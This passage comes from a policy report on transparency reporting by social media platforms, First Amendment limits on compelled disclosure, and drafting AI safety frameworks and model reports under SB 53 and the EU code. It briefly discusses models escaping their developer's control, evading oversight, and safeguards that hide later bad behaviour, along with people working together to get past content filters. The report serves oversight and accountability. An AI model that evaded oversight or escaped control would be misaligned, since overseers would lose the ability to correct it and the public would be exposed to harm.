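Drolsbach and Pröllochs, in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), analyzed 156 million entries from the database's first two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, formerly Twitter. TikTok may moderate much more strictly, or the companies may have counted different things. The gap is about as large as the one between Twitter and Facebook in 2018, and neither gap alone shows which service is safer.

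X also reported that it used no automation to find posts or make decisions. That is hard to believe for a service of its size, and X's own transparency report described automated systems for finding content that broke its rules.

In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2025), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci checked all 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days against the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers blamed both the platforms, which had only partly followed the database's structure, and the structure itself, which did not fit some of the decisions platforms had to report.

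Kaushal and colleagues reached a similar view in *Automated Transparency* (2024), which combines a legal analysis with a study of 131 million entries from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but thought the database left platforms too much discretion over how to describe their decisions. Platforms almost always cited their own rules rather than the law. This may be lawful, and it is often quicker, since a moderator can apply a company rule without knowing the criminal law of 27 countries. But as a result, a database created under a law about illegal content mostly records the enforcement of company rules, which differ between platforms and can change at any time.

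*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), by Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, examined 1.58 billion moderation decisions from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament election. It found that the problems from the database's first months had largely persisted, despite the additional data. It also found no significant change in how platforms moderated around the vote, but the researchers could not tell whether the platforms had done nothing special or the categories were too coarse to show what they did.

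The Commission revised the database's fields in July 2025 to match the new template, so these studies do not describe the current version exactly. Their method is still useful, because outsiders can find errors by comparing two sets of figures from the same company for the same period, without access to internal records. They cannot make this comparison when an AI developer publishes only one annual total.

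### Measures that Meta chose for itself

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has published figures on how it enforces its own rules since 2018. For years it highlighted the *proactive rate*, the share of the content it acted on that it had found before any user reported it:

Proactive rate = content the company found first ÷ all content the company acted on

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, meaning the share of removed content that the company found before users reported it, was about 97% in 2021. The rate leaves out everything the company missed, so it does not mean that Facebook caught 97% of the hate speech on its service. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages, and the company finds 38 itself and removes two more after complaints. Its proactive rate is 95%, although it has removed only 4% of the hateful messages. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed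 in 2021 included a similar estimate, that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech.

Meta replied, with some justification, that prevalence was the better measure. Prevalence estimates how much harmful content people see, using a random sample instead of complaints or removals. By Meta's figures, the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook fell by about half between mid-2020 and mid-2021, to 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. Neither the DSA nor the NetzDG required platforms to report prevalence, though it reflects users' experience better than anything in Facebook's NetzDG report.

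Meta also hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures. EY reported in 2022 that Meta had fairly stated its metrics for the last quarter of 2021 and that its internal controls worked, which is evidence that Meta did not invent the numbers. But EY checked them against Meta's own definitions and was not asked whether those definitions captured the harm that people cared about. If Meta narrows its definition of hate speech, as it did in January 2025, the reported prevalence can fall while users see the same posts. A worldwide average can also hide a country where the problem is far worse.

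Meta's report on widely viewed content was selective in a cruder way. Journalists had used CrowdTangle, Meta's own data tool, to publish lists of the posts that got the most reactions and comments, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Meta objected that reactions did not measure how many people saw a post. In August 2021 it published a report on the most viewed content from April to June, and that content looked fairly harmless.

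Two days later Alba and Mac revealed in The New York Times that Meta had prepared a report on January to March and shelved it. The most viewed link that quarter, with nearly 54 million views, was to a news article about a doctor who died after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine. Executives had worried the report would look bad. Meta released it the day after the Times story, saying it had held the report back to make fixes to its system.

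Meta's argument about views was sound, and the figures in the second report may well have been accurate, but the company could look at the results before deciding whether to publish them. EY's audit would not have caught this, because an auditor who checks published numbers doesn't see the unpublished ones. A legal duty to publish fixed measures on fixed dates removes most of that choice, which AI developers still have for most safety tests.

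### The first risk assessments and audits

Each year, very large services under the DSA must also assess the systemic risks they create, such as harm to children, elections or public health. They must then reduce those risks and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. These duties are the part of the DSA most similar to a safety framework. OpenAI will have to meet them for ChatGPT, even though the duty to submit statements of reasons applies only to online platforms.

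The largest services carried out their first assessments in 2023, but the public versions did not appear until late November 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, reviewed them in March 2025 and complained that the companies had concentrated on harmful posts by users and paid too little attention to their own designs, such as the systems that recommend what to watch next. Companies listed many safeguards but gave little data on whether they worked, and showed little sign of having consulted the people at risk.

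The companies could fairly answer that nobody had done this before and that the law let them remove confidential information from the public versions. The lack of data is harder to excuse, because a company that limits late-night notifications to teenagers can measure how many they received before and after the change. Without such figures, readers can't tell whether a safeguard had any effect.

Auditors give each duty one of three grades: positive, positive with comments or negative. They can easily check whether a platform has published a contact address, but there is no agreed test of whether it has done enough to protect users' mental health. Auditors therefore relied heavily on benchmarks that the companies supplied. Daniel Holznagel criticized this reliance in *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025). He also objected that auditors had declined to judge some duties because the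 Commission was already investigating them, which left the public without an audit opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

The Illinois audits could have the same problem, because developers write their own safety frameworks. If a developer promises to test "where appropriate", an auditor would find it almost impossible to show that the developer broke that promise.

### What the reports achieved

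Despite these problems, the reports gave people outside the companies information they had lacked. An observer quoted by Digiday called moderation "a black box" before the first German reports. In June 2020 the head of the Federal Office of Justice told the Bundestag that the reports had provided the first statistics on the volume of complaints. They also made it possible to see that Twitter's count was 300 times Facebook's, and for the regulator to punish incomplete reporting.

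The reports also corrected some guesses. Taylor Wessing described them as showing that most complaints led to removal, but the 28% average suggests that most did not. Each generation of rules responded to the failures of the last. The DSA's template addresses the incompatible formats of the first reports, and its database gives researchers a source to check totals against.

There is much less evidence that reporting reduced harm. Heldt thought the NetzDG might have made networks remove hate speech faster but found that the reports contained too little detail to confirm it. Peukert believes the law probably encouraged the large networks to tighten their own rules, but that would be an effect of the whole law, not of publishing figures. As with the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, it is easier to show that organizations responded than that people were better off.

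For anyone reading an AI company's disclosures, the failures are at least easy to recognize once they have a name.

| Failure on social media | Sign by which to recognize it | Matching hazard in AI disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook put its legal complaint form where few users would find it | Far fewer complaints per user than at similar services | A chatbot company hides its report button and presents the low count as proof of safety |
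| NetzDG reports left out most decisions under company rules | Two reports by one company give very different totals for the same period | A company counts complaints about illegal outputs but not those about its usage policy |
| Reports, posts and alleged crimes all passed for "complaints" | The total has no stated unit, or changes between documents | One company counts messages and another counts conversations or users |
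| X reported no automated moderation at all | Every entry has the same value in a field that should vary | A developer gives every incident the same severity |
| Meta highlighted its proactive rate | The denominator includes only cases the company already caught | A developer reports the share of detected attacks that it blocked, ignoring those it never detected |
| Meta shelved an unflattering report | A series starts late, skips a period or changes its measure after a bad result | A developer runs ten safety tests and publishes the seven with good results |
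| Auditors used benchmarks supplied by the companies | The audit criteria come from the company's management | An auditor confirms that a developer followed a framework too vague to break |
| Risk assessments listed safeguards without results | No figures from before and after a safeguard took effect | A model report describes a filter but not how often it fails |

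## What a law may force companies to publish, and what they may withhold

A law could address hidden complaint forms and selective figures by specifying what companies must count and publish. In the United States, the First Amendment limits such laws because it restricts the government's power to force people and companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. A court can strike down a badly worded reporting requirement. Even under a valid law, companies may withhold some information, and readers need a way to tell good reasons for withholding it from bad ones.

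### How courts review compelled disclosure

An American court first decides what kind of speech a disclosure law compels. If the law makes a company express a view on a matter of public debate, the court applies *strict scrutiny*, a test that states rarely pass. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest.

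Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, which is roughly speech about an actual or possible sale. Most of these laws face *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires them to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The loosest test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome.

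*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed that this test does not cover every accurate disclosure, so a law can fail even if it requires only true statements. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post an accurate notice about the state's free or low-cost services, which included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is a controversial subject.

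### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X sued in 2023. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and declined to block the law, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ordered him to block part of it.

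| What AB 587 asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whether the terms of service define hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug distribution, and how | Blocked |
| Existing policies on those categories | Blocked |
| Numbers of posts flagged, acted on, viewed and appealed, broken down by those categories | Blocked |
| The current terms of service and any changes | Left undecided, still in force |
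| How automated systems enforce the terms, and when people review decisions | Left undecided, still in force |
| How the company responds to user reports | Left undecided, still in force |

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith wrote for a unanimous panel that the blocked questions forced a company to give its opinion on disputed subjects. For example, a platform that says whether it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation has taken a political position. The company could answer that it had no definition, but that answer would also draw criticism. When California argued that the law was only a transparency measure, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" The panel held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and companies had no economic motive to write them, so it applied strict scrutiny.

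California did not argue that the law could pass that test. The panel suggested narrower alternatives, such as having a company publish a sample of removed posts without explaining its reasons, but did not promise that these would be constitutional.

The court's reasoning is less convincing on the statistics. The court explains at length why a definition of hate speech is an opinion, but it rejects the counts mainly because they use the same categories. The number of posts a company removed under its own hate speech rule is a fact, even if people dispute the rule. Another court could treat the counts separately from the definitions.

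The case settled in February 2025. California accepted that the three blocked parts violated the First Amendment and paid X $345,576 toward its costs, and X dropped its challenge to the rest, according to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. The attorney general's office told Courthouse News that it would enforce what remained. Platforms must still explain how users can flag content and how quickly they can expect a response. Goldman, a longtime critic of such laws, thinks the surviving duty to describe moderation practices is also unconstitutional. He says that if he ran a platform's compliance team, he would keep its terms vague to avoid breaching them by accident. An AI developer has the same incentive when it writes a safety framework that the law will require it to follow.

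Courts elsewhere may disagree with the Ninth Circuit. New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act covers nearly the same categories as California's law (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *Court says X must disclose its content moderation policies*). In August 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan rejected X's First Amendment challenge to the New York law, finding that it required factual and uncontroversial information (Stempel, Reuters, 2026). Until a higher court settles the matter, New York may be able to ask platforms questions that California can't.

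### Applying the doctrine to AI duties

The most useful precedent for AI laws may be a case about drug prices. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases, and by default the state posts the reports online. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Judge Koh (2025) held that the reports were commercial speech because they concerned particular products on sale, and that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. One judge dissented in part, arguing that a company's explanation of its pricing strategy was not commercial speech. The manufacturers' association (PhRMA, 2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to review the decision.

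The ruling also distinguished reports to a government from statements to the public. According to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*, a duty to report to the government now faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if it requires a political or ideological statement. SB 53's confidential incident reports should therefore be fairly safe, since they describe what happened and when.

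*Publishing a safety framework* is a requirement more open to legal challenge, because the developer must address the public directly about a category of harm that the legislature defined. A challenger could argue that the chance of AI killing more than 50 people is a disputed political question, and that SB 53 makes a company discuss it in the state's terms. California could answer that the developer chooses its own methods and thresholds, and describes only its own products. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also much stronger than its interest in helping people choose a social network. But SB 53 already has a confidential channel to the state, which a challenger could call a less restrictive alternative to publication. California would then need to show what publication adds, such as criticism from outside researchers.

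A requirement to report test results is easier to defend if it covers facts about a particular model. "The model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly" is a factual statement, much like a report of what a drug costs to make. A statement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable to society would be closer to an opinion. A careful drafter would require the score, the method and the developer's own threshold, so that readers can judge the risk for themselves.

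A requirement to count complaints by category comes closest to what the Ninth Circuit blocked. The court would probably also block a California law that required chatbot companies to count complaints about "misinformation" or "extremism". Requiring totals, response times and numbers of reversed decisions carries less legal risk because companies can report them without using disputed categories. A state could also let each company use its own categories, but the companies' totals would then be hard to compare. The DSA can require counts by type of illegal content because American free speech law does not apply to it.

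Wording can reduce the conflict, as EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued about a Maryland bill that would have required chatbot operators to accept and review complaints. The bill covered outputs "concerning" self-harm, which would include messages that discourage it or refer people to a crisis line. EPIC proposed covering outputs that encourage self-harm, which few companies would defend as their own expression. The narrower wording also produces a better statistic, because a rise in the count would mean more dangerous answers, not just more conversations about suicide.

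A 2022 New York law requires social networks to disclose how they will respond to user reports of hateful conduct, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Volokh v. James* (2023). In June 2026 the state's highest court concluded that the law was probably constitutional because companies need not adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) reported. A federal appeals court still has to rule in the case. Under the state court's reasoning, a state could require an AI company to run a complaint channel and explain how it works, as long as the company decides which outputs break its rules.

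### xAI's challenge to the training data law

A pending case will test whether a law may require *disclosing training data*. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the data used to train them. The summary covers 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Unlike SB 53, the law has no size threshold.

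Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block California's AI training data law on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but said the evidence did not yet show whether the law demanded more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough for an injunction.

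The trade secret argument failed because xAI described the industry in general and did not claim that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. xAI also conceded in its complaint that many developers' datasets overlap. The judge noted, in addressing the vagueness argument, that xAI objected to the word "dataset" being undefined but used it throughout the complaint.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), while xAI says that "consumer curiosity" cannot justify them, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court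 had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The ruling could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though the appeal concerns neither law. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would mostly be limited to AB 2013. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the judges apply strict scrutiny, companies could use the decision against the frontier laws of all three states. The article adds that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization supports California in the case, expects the state to win. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there could adopt its reasoning.

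### What SB 53 requires of a company that redacts

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It does not list embarrassment or fear of lawsuits as grounds for redaction. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it in the published version, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns companies that excessive redaction can defeat the purpose of the document.

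These duties apply only to text that the developer wrote and then removed. A developer that writes "we test for biological risks using appropriate methods" has nothing to redact or explain, although that sentence gives readers less information than a detailed page with three lines blacked out. A regulator who counts redactions would therefore reward the vaguer company. The regulator would do better to check first whether the document describes each required subject in enough detail for someone to verify that the company did what it promised.

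California exempts incident reports from its public records act, so a company can send the state a full account without preparing a public version or justifying each omission. The exemption encourages candor, especially in the first days, when the company may not yet know the cause and publishing an early account could help attackers. But while readers of a redacted framework can see that something is missing, someone who requests an incident report can't tell how serious the incident was or whether officials did anything about it, and an annual summary without company names doesn't answer either question.

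Oregon's drug price law keeps trade secrets off the state's website unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020 manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. By the end of 2023 the total had passed 10,500, and the state had not published any of them. The Ninth Circuit rejected the manufacturers' argument that the exception was on its face an unconstitutional taking of property, so other states have some room to copy it. But such an exception changes little unless an agency has the staff and the will to reject weak claims.

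### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a rival could copy expensive work. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI told the court that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later argued that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what to collect. This argument is plausible for a dataset nobody else has but much weaker for a safety test result, since a competitor gains little by learning that a model failed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a danger of secrecy, which is that a few large companies control what everyone else can learn about systems that shape public information.

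Disclosure can also help offenders. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people who make child sexual abuse images with AI work together to get around safeguards. If a developer published the phrases its filter blocks, these offenders would use others. Most content filters become easier to evade once people know how they work, unlike a well-designed cipher, which stays secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

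Secrecy can do harm here too. Kale and colleagues list developers' habit of publishing only high-level descriptions among the reasons strong guarantees of child safety are hard to achieve. Researchers can't point out a gap in a safeguard they know nothing about, while offenders may find it by trial and error. The argument for secrecy is stronger for methods than for results. If a company reports that its filter missed 8% of prohibited requests, that may encourage persistent offenders, but they won't learn which requests got through.

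Training data raises the same problem. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain material from the training data is probably the best protection against misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't confirm the removal without some disclosure. But a full list of the removed papers would show someone planning an attack what to read. The developer could withhold the list and publish the subjects it filtered, the share of documents it removed and the result of a test done afterwards.

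Users' conversations need protection because the secrets in them belong to the users, not the company. Under EPIC's draft for Maryland, companies would have sent the state every complaint and its outcome each year, without personal data. Deleting names is not always enough. A conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may identify the person who wrote it. A table showing a single complaint from a particular school may also identify the person who complained, so companies can combine small categories or withhold very low counts. But privacy is no reason to hide how many complaints a company rejected.

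### A test for redactions

Anyone judging a redaction can ask four questions:

1. Who could do what harm with this passage? "Security reasons" is not an answer, but "a user could learn which phrases avoid the filter" is.
2. Would the passage tell that person anything new? If the method already circulates online, hiding it mainly protects the company's reputation.
3. Could the company remove less, or publish the passage later, for example once it has fixed the flaw?
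4. Can readers still tell whether the company kept its promise? If not, someone independent should see the full text, such as an auditor with confidential access.

| Material | Reasonable to withhold | Should still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Test of help with making a pathogen | The questions and the model's answers | The score, the threshold, who graded it and whether safeguards were on |
| Filter for child abuse material | Blocked terms and exact settings | How often the filter failed, and on how large a test |
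| Protection of the model against theft | Network layout and unrepaired weaknesses | Which attackers the protection should stop, and whether outsiders tested it |
| User complaint about advice on self-harm | The conversation and anything that identifies the user | The type of harm, the decision and the time it took |

If a developer removes half a page on pathogen tests and writes only "redacted for public safety", it has given a permitted reason, but readers can't judge whether that reason applies. A better note would read: "We withheld 40 test questions because they show which laboratory steps the model explains well. The score and our limit for release appear above." This reveals nothing useful to an attacker, and if the score is above the limit, readers can ask why the company released the model.

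## Writing the safety framework and the report for each model

A large developer's safety framework sets the rules in advance, and each model report records how the company applied them to one model. Outsiders judge the developer by comparing the two, so a vague rule in the framework makes even a long model report hard to assess.

### What SB 53 requires in a framework

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". These risks can arise in three ways. A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The definition of catastrophic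 risk excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so a test of weapons advice needs to compare the model's help with what a determined person could learn without it.

A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects. The left column below paraphrases the statute, and the right column gives drafting advice that goes further than the law.

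| Subject the framework must cover | What a reader would need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| National and international standards, and industry best practices | The name and edition of each standard, and any parts the company does not follow |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The test, the score that crosses the threshold, and how often the company runs the test |
| Mitigations | The safeguard that each threshold requires, and how well it must work |
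| Review before release or extensive internal use | Who decides, on what evidence, and who can overrule the decision |
| Outside assessment | What outsiders assess, what access they get, and when the company may go without them |
| Updates to the framework | Which events start a review, and how large a change to a model calls for a new model report |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Which attackers the protection should stop, and who tests it |
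| Critical safety incidents | Who decides that one has happened, and how quickly |
| Internal governance | Job titles, powers and reporting lines |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Which uses need approval, and how staff would notice a model evading oversight |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the list includes security as a separate item.

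SB 53 requires a description of each subject but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer could probably comply on outside assessment by writing that it rarely hires outside assessors. The framework matters most for models that a company uses only internally. A developer doesn't have to publish a model report until it makes the model available to others, so the framework may be the only public document that applies to an internal model.

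### What New York, Illinois and the EU add

New York's ten subjects are the same as California's, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. No court has interpreted the difference. A company that wants a single framework for every state should follow New York's wording, because a page of general principles without procedures would be hard to defend as detailed. New York's Department of Financial Services may also consider requiring further publications, such as information after a critical safety incident, so the state's list could grow without a new statute.

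From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's act requires a framework on the same ten subjects. It also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their model reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". It doesn't specify a format, but a plain data file with one row per test would do. The yearly auditor must examine whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out its rules and given them real power, which is a good reason to include job titles in the text.

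The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most demanding list of requirements. A company that signs the code must divide risks into tiers, justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. It must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model. Between full assessments it must run lighter tests at set points, for example after a certain amount of time or computing power.

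The code also requires the developer to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and to explain its assumptions. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability for each date. The forecasts give the Commission's AI Office some warning, and a year later the office can check whether the developer's forecasts tend to be wrong.

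Most of this material goes to the AI Office alone. Signatories must give it the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and the model report by the time they release the model. Only national security law justifies redactions in that report. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* adds a separate set of model documentation, which signatories must keep up to date. The Commission could enforce the underlying rules only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

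The code lets a developer publish its documents and lists a public link as one way to deliver the model report. A company that must meet both EU and California requirements could write the full European version first, then make the public version by deleting passages and marking each deletion, since a separate public summary would hide what was left out.

Drafters can start from an example framework by METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI models. The example follows the European code, and its key shows which passages derive from which part of the code. A company can do the same in its own framework by adding a table that lists each legal requirement and the page that meets it. The table takes an afternoon to make and saves regulators, auditors and journalists from searching for each passage.

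### What a model report must contain

In all three states, every frontier developer must publish seven basic items when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to communicate with the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

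Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the other steps they took under the framework, and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer may put all of this in a longer system card.

The means of communication is the closest these laws come to making developers run their own reporting channel for ordinary users, but they don't require anyone to read the messages, answer them or keep a record. An email address at the end of a 200-page document would probably comply. A more useful entry would list separate addresses for harmful outputs and security flaws, the languages the staff can read, and when the sender can expect an answer.

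The state laws don't specify how to present a test result, so the European code is the better guide there. It calls for a description of the tasks in each test, the scoring method, comparisons with human performance where these apply, and how the testers *elicited* the model's abilities. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it tools or several attempts.

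Suppose a framework sets a limit of 60 correct answers out of 100 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The model gets 48 right when testers ask each question once. When they give it a search tool and keep the best of ten attempts, it gets 66. A report that gives only the first figure is accurate, but its readers won't learn that a patient user with ordinary tools would get a score above the limit from the model.

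Even the score of 48 is less certain than it looks. If the 100 questions are a random sample of all the questions the company could have asked, then the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

The model's true rate could therefore be from about 38% to 58%. A model that scored 55% could easily have a true rate above the limit of 60%. A developer can deal with this by asking more questions or setting the limit lower. The report should give the number of questions so that readers can calculate the range themselves.

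The code also requires at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These must be chosen at random, because a company that picks its own examples will be tempted to choose favorable ones, such as polite refusals. The developer can reserve samples that are too dangerous to publish for the AI Office or an auditor. The code also calls for a description of each safeguard's purpose and limitations. For instance, training a model on examples of bad behavior may make later bad behavior harder to spot, and the report should say so.

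### Turning a vague sentence into a commitment

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of twelve companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. It was often unclear who had the final say. An invented sentence in the same style might read:

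> If a model shows signs of dangerous biological capabilities, we may consider delaying its release and will apply additional safeguards as appropriate.

No conduct by the company could break this promise. It decides what counts as a sign and which safeguards are appropriate, and it has agreed only that it may think about a delay. A version that someone could check would be longer:

> In the 30 days before a planned release, we will run our laboratory troubleshooting test on the model, with safeguards off and the tools listed in the annex. If the model scores 50 or more out of 100, we will not release it until an outside evaluator finds that our safeguards block at least 98% of 2,000 prohibited requests. The chief risk officer, who has no role in research or sales, will decide whether to release the model within ten working days of receiving the evaluator's result. She will sign a record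 of both scores and her reasons. We will publish the scores and the decision in the model report and keep the record for five years.

| Part | In the vague sentence | In the rewritten commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Signs of dangerous biological capabilities" | A score of 50 or more on a named test, under stated conditions |
| Measure | A possible delay and "additional safeguards" | No release until the safeguards block 98% of prohibited requests |
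| Person responsible | "We" | The chief risk officer |
| Date | None | Test within 30 days before release; decision within ten working days |
| Record | None | A signed decision, with the scores in the model report |

The trigger and the measure form what Stelling and colleagues call an "if-then" relationship. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a set level too. The choice of the chief risk officer follows a model that the European code offers companies for dividing responsibility. Executives in charge of research or products own the risks their work creates, while an executive with no responsibility for that work monitors how they manage those risks. Without that separation, the person who decides whether to delay a product may have a bonus that depends on its release.

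The company could still get around a commitment like this by replacing the test with an easier one, hiring a second evaluator after the first finds the safeguards too weak, or giving 500 selected customers access and saying it hasn't released the model yet. The annex should specify the version of the test, require the company to report every run and every evaluator, and define release to include limited access. A precise commitment isn't necessarily strict. Safeguards that block 98% of 2,000 prohibited requests let 40 through, which some biologists may think is far too many. But they can see the number and object to it, which they couldn't have done with the vague sentence.

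Developers have a reasonable argument for looser wording, because they are writing rules for models that do not exist yet, and a test that seems sensible now may prove within months to measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic given this uncertainty. A precise promise also carries more legal risk, because SB 53 holds a large developer to its own framework.

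A narrow exception can meet most of the need for flexibility. The framework could let the chief risk officer replace a test if two outside specialists confirm in writing that it no longer measures the danger, and if the company publishes their reasons before it releases the model. If a safeguard doesn't exist yet, the company can commit to publishing a design by a set date and to limiting the model's use until then. Stelling and colleagues found that providers tended to promise to develop mitigations without specifying them in advance. With a deadline, readers can at least tell when a promised design is late.

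Some frameworks define risk relative to competitors, so a company might drop a safeguard because a rival has released a similar model without one. Companies do face commercial pressure, but if several adopt this clause, each can justify a lower standard by pointing to the others. A company that insists on the clause should have to name the rival model, publish its evidence that the model is comparable, and state what it will do regardless of competition.

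### When to revise a framework, and how to explain the change

All three state laws require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statutes don't define "material". Raising the limit from 50 to 60 clearly qualifies, but correcting a job title does not. Replacing "will" with "may" in one sentence could matter more than adding a chapter, because it can make a commitment optional.

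The statutes also do not specify which version of a framework binds a developer between the day it makes a change and the day it publishes it, up to 30 days later. A developer might loosen a rule on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule on the tenth and publish the change on the thirtieth. It can remove the doubt by writing in its framework that no change takes effect until it is published.

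Signatories of the European code must assess their framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework no longer works or that they are no longer following it. The code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in how the company develops models, and a safeguard that has become less effective. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the company's models now and over the next 12 months, and whether the company followed it, including every instance in which it did not and why. American law requires no such list, though the Illinois auditor will have to describe material deviations.

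Each update under the code needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. These details are useful because companies revise their frameworks often. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that, without a changelog, outsiders could not easily tell a weakened rule from a sensible adjustment.

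"We updated our biological thresholds to reflect the latest research" is a poor justification, because it could be used for either raising or lowering them. A better one would read: "We raised the limit from 50 to 60 after outside biologists found that 12 questions had answers in standard textbooks. This makes the rule less strict. The model we plan to release in May scored 54, so it would have needed extra safeguards under the old limit." A company may be reluctant to publish that last sentence, but it would help readers judge whether the product schedule influenced the change.

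In the three states, a developer must also write a new model report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a model, and its framework must explain how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer could therefore define the term so narrowly that it rarely has to report. The code is stricter, requiring a signatory to update the report when something materially undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable, such as new tools that let the model do more. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

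### How good the published documents are

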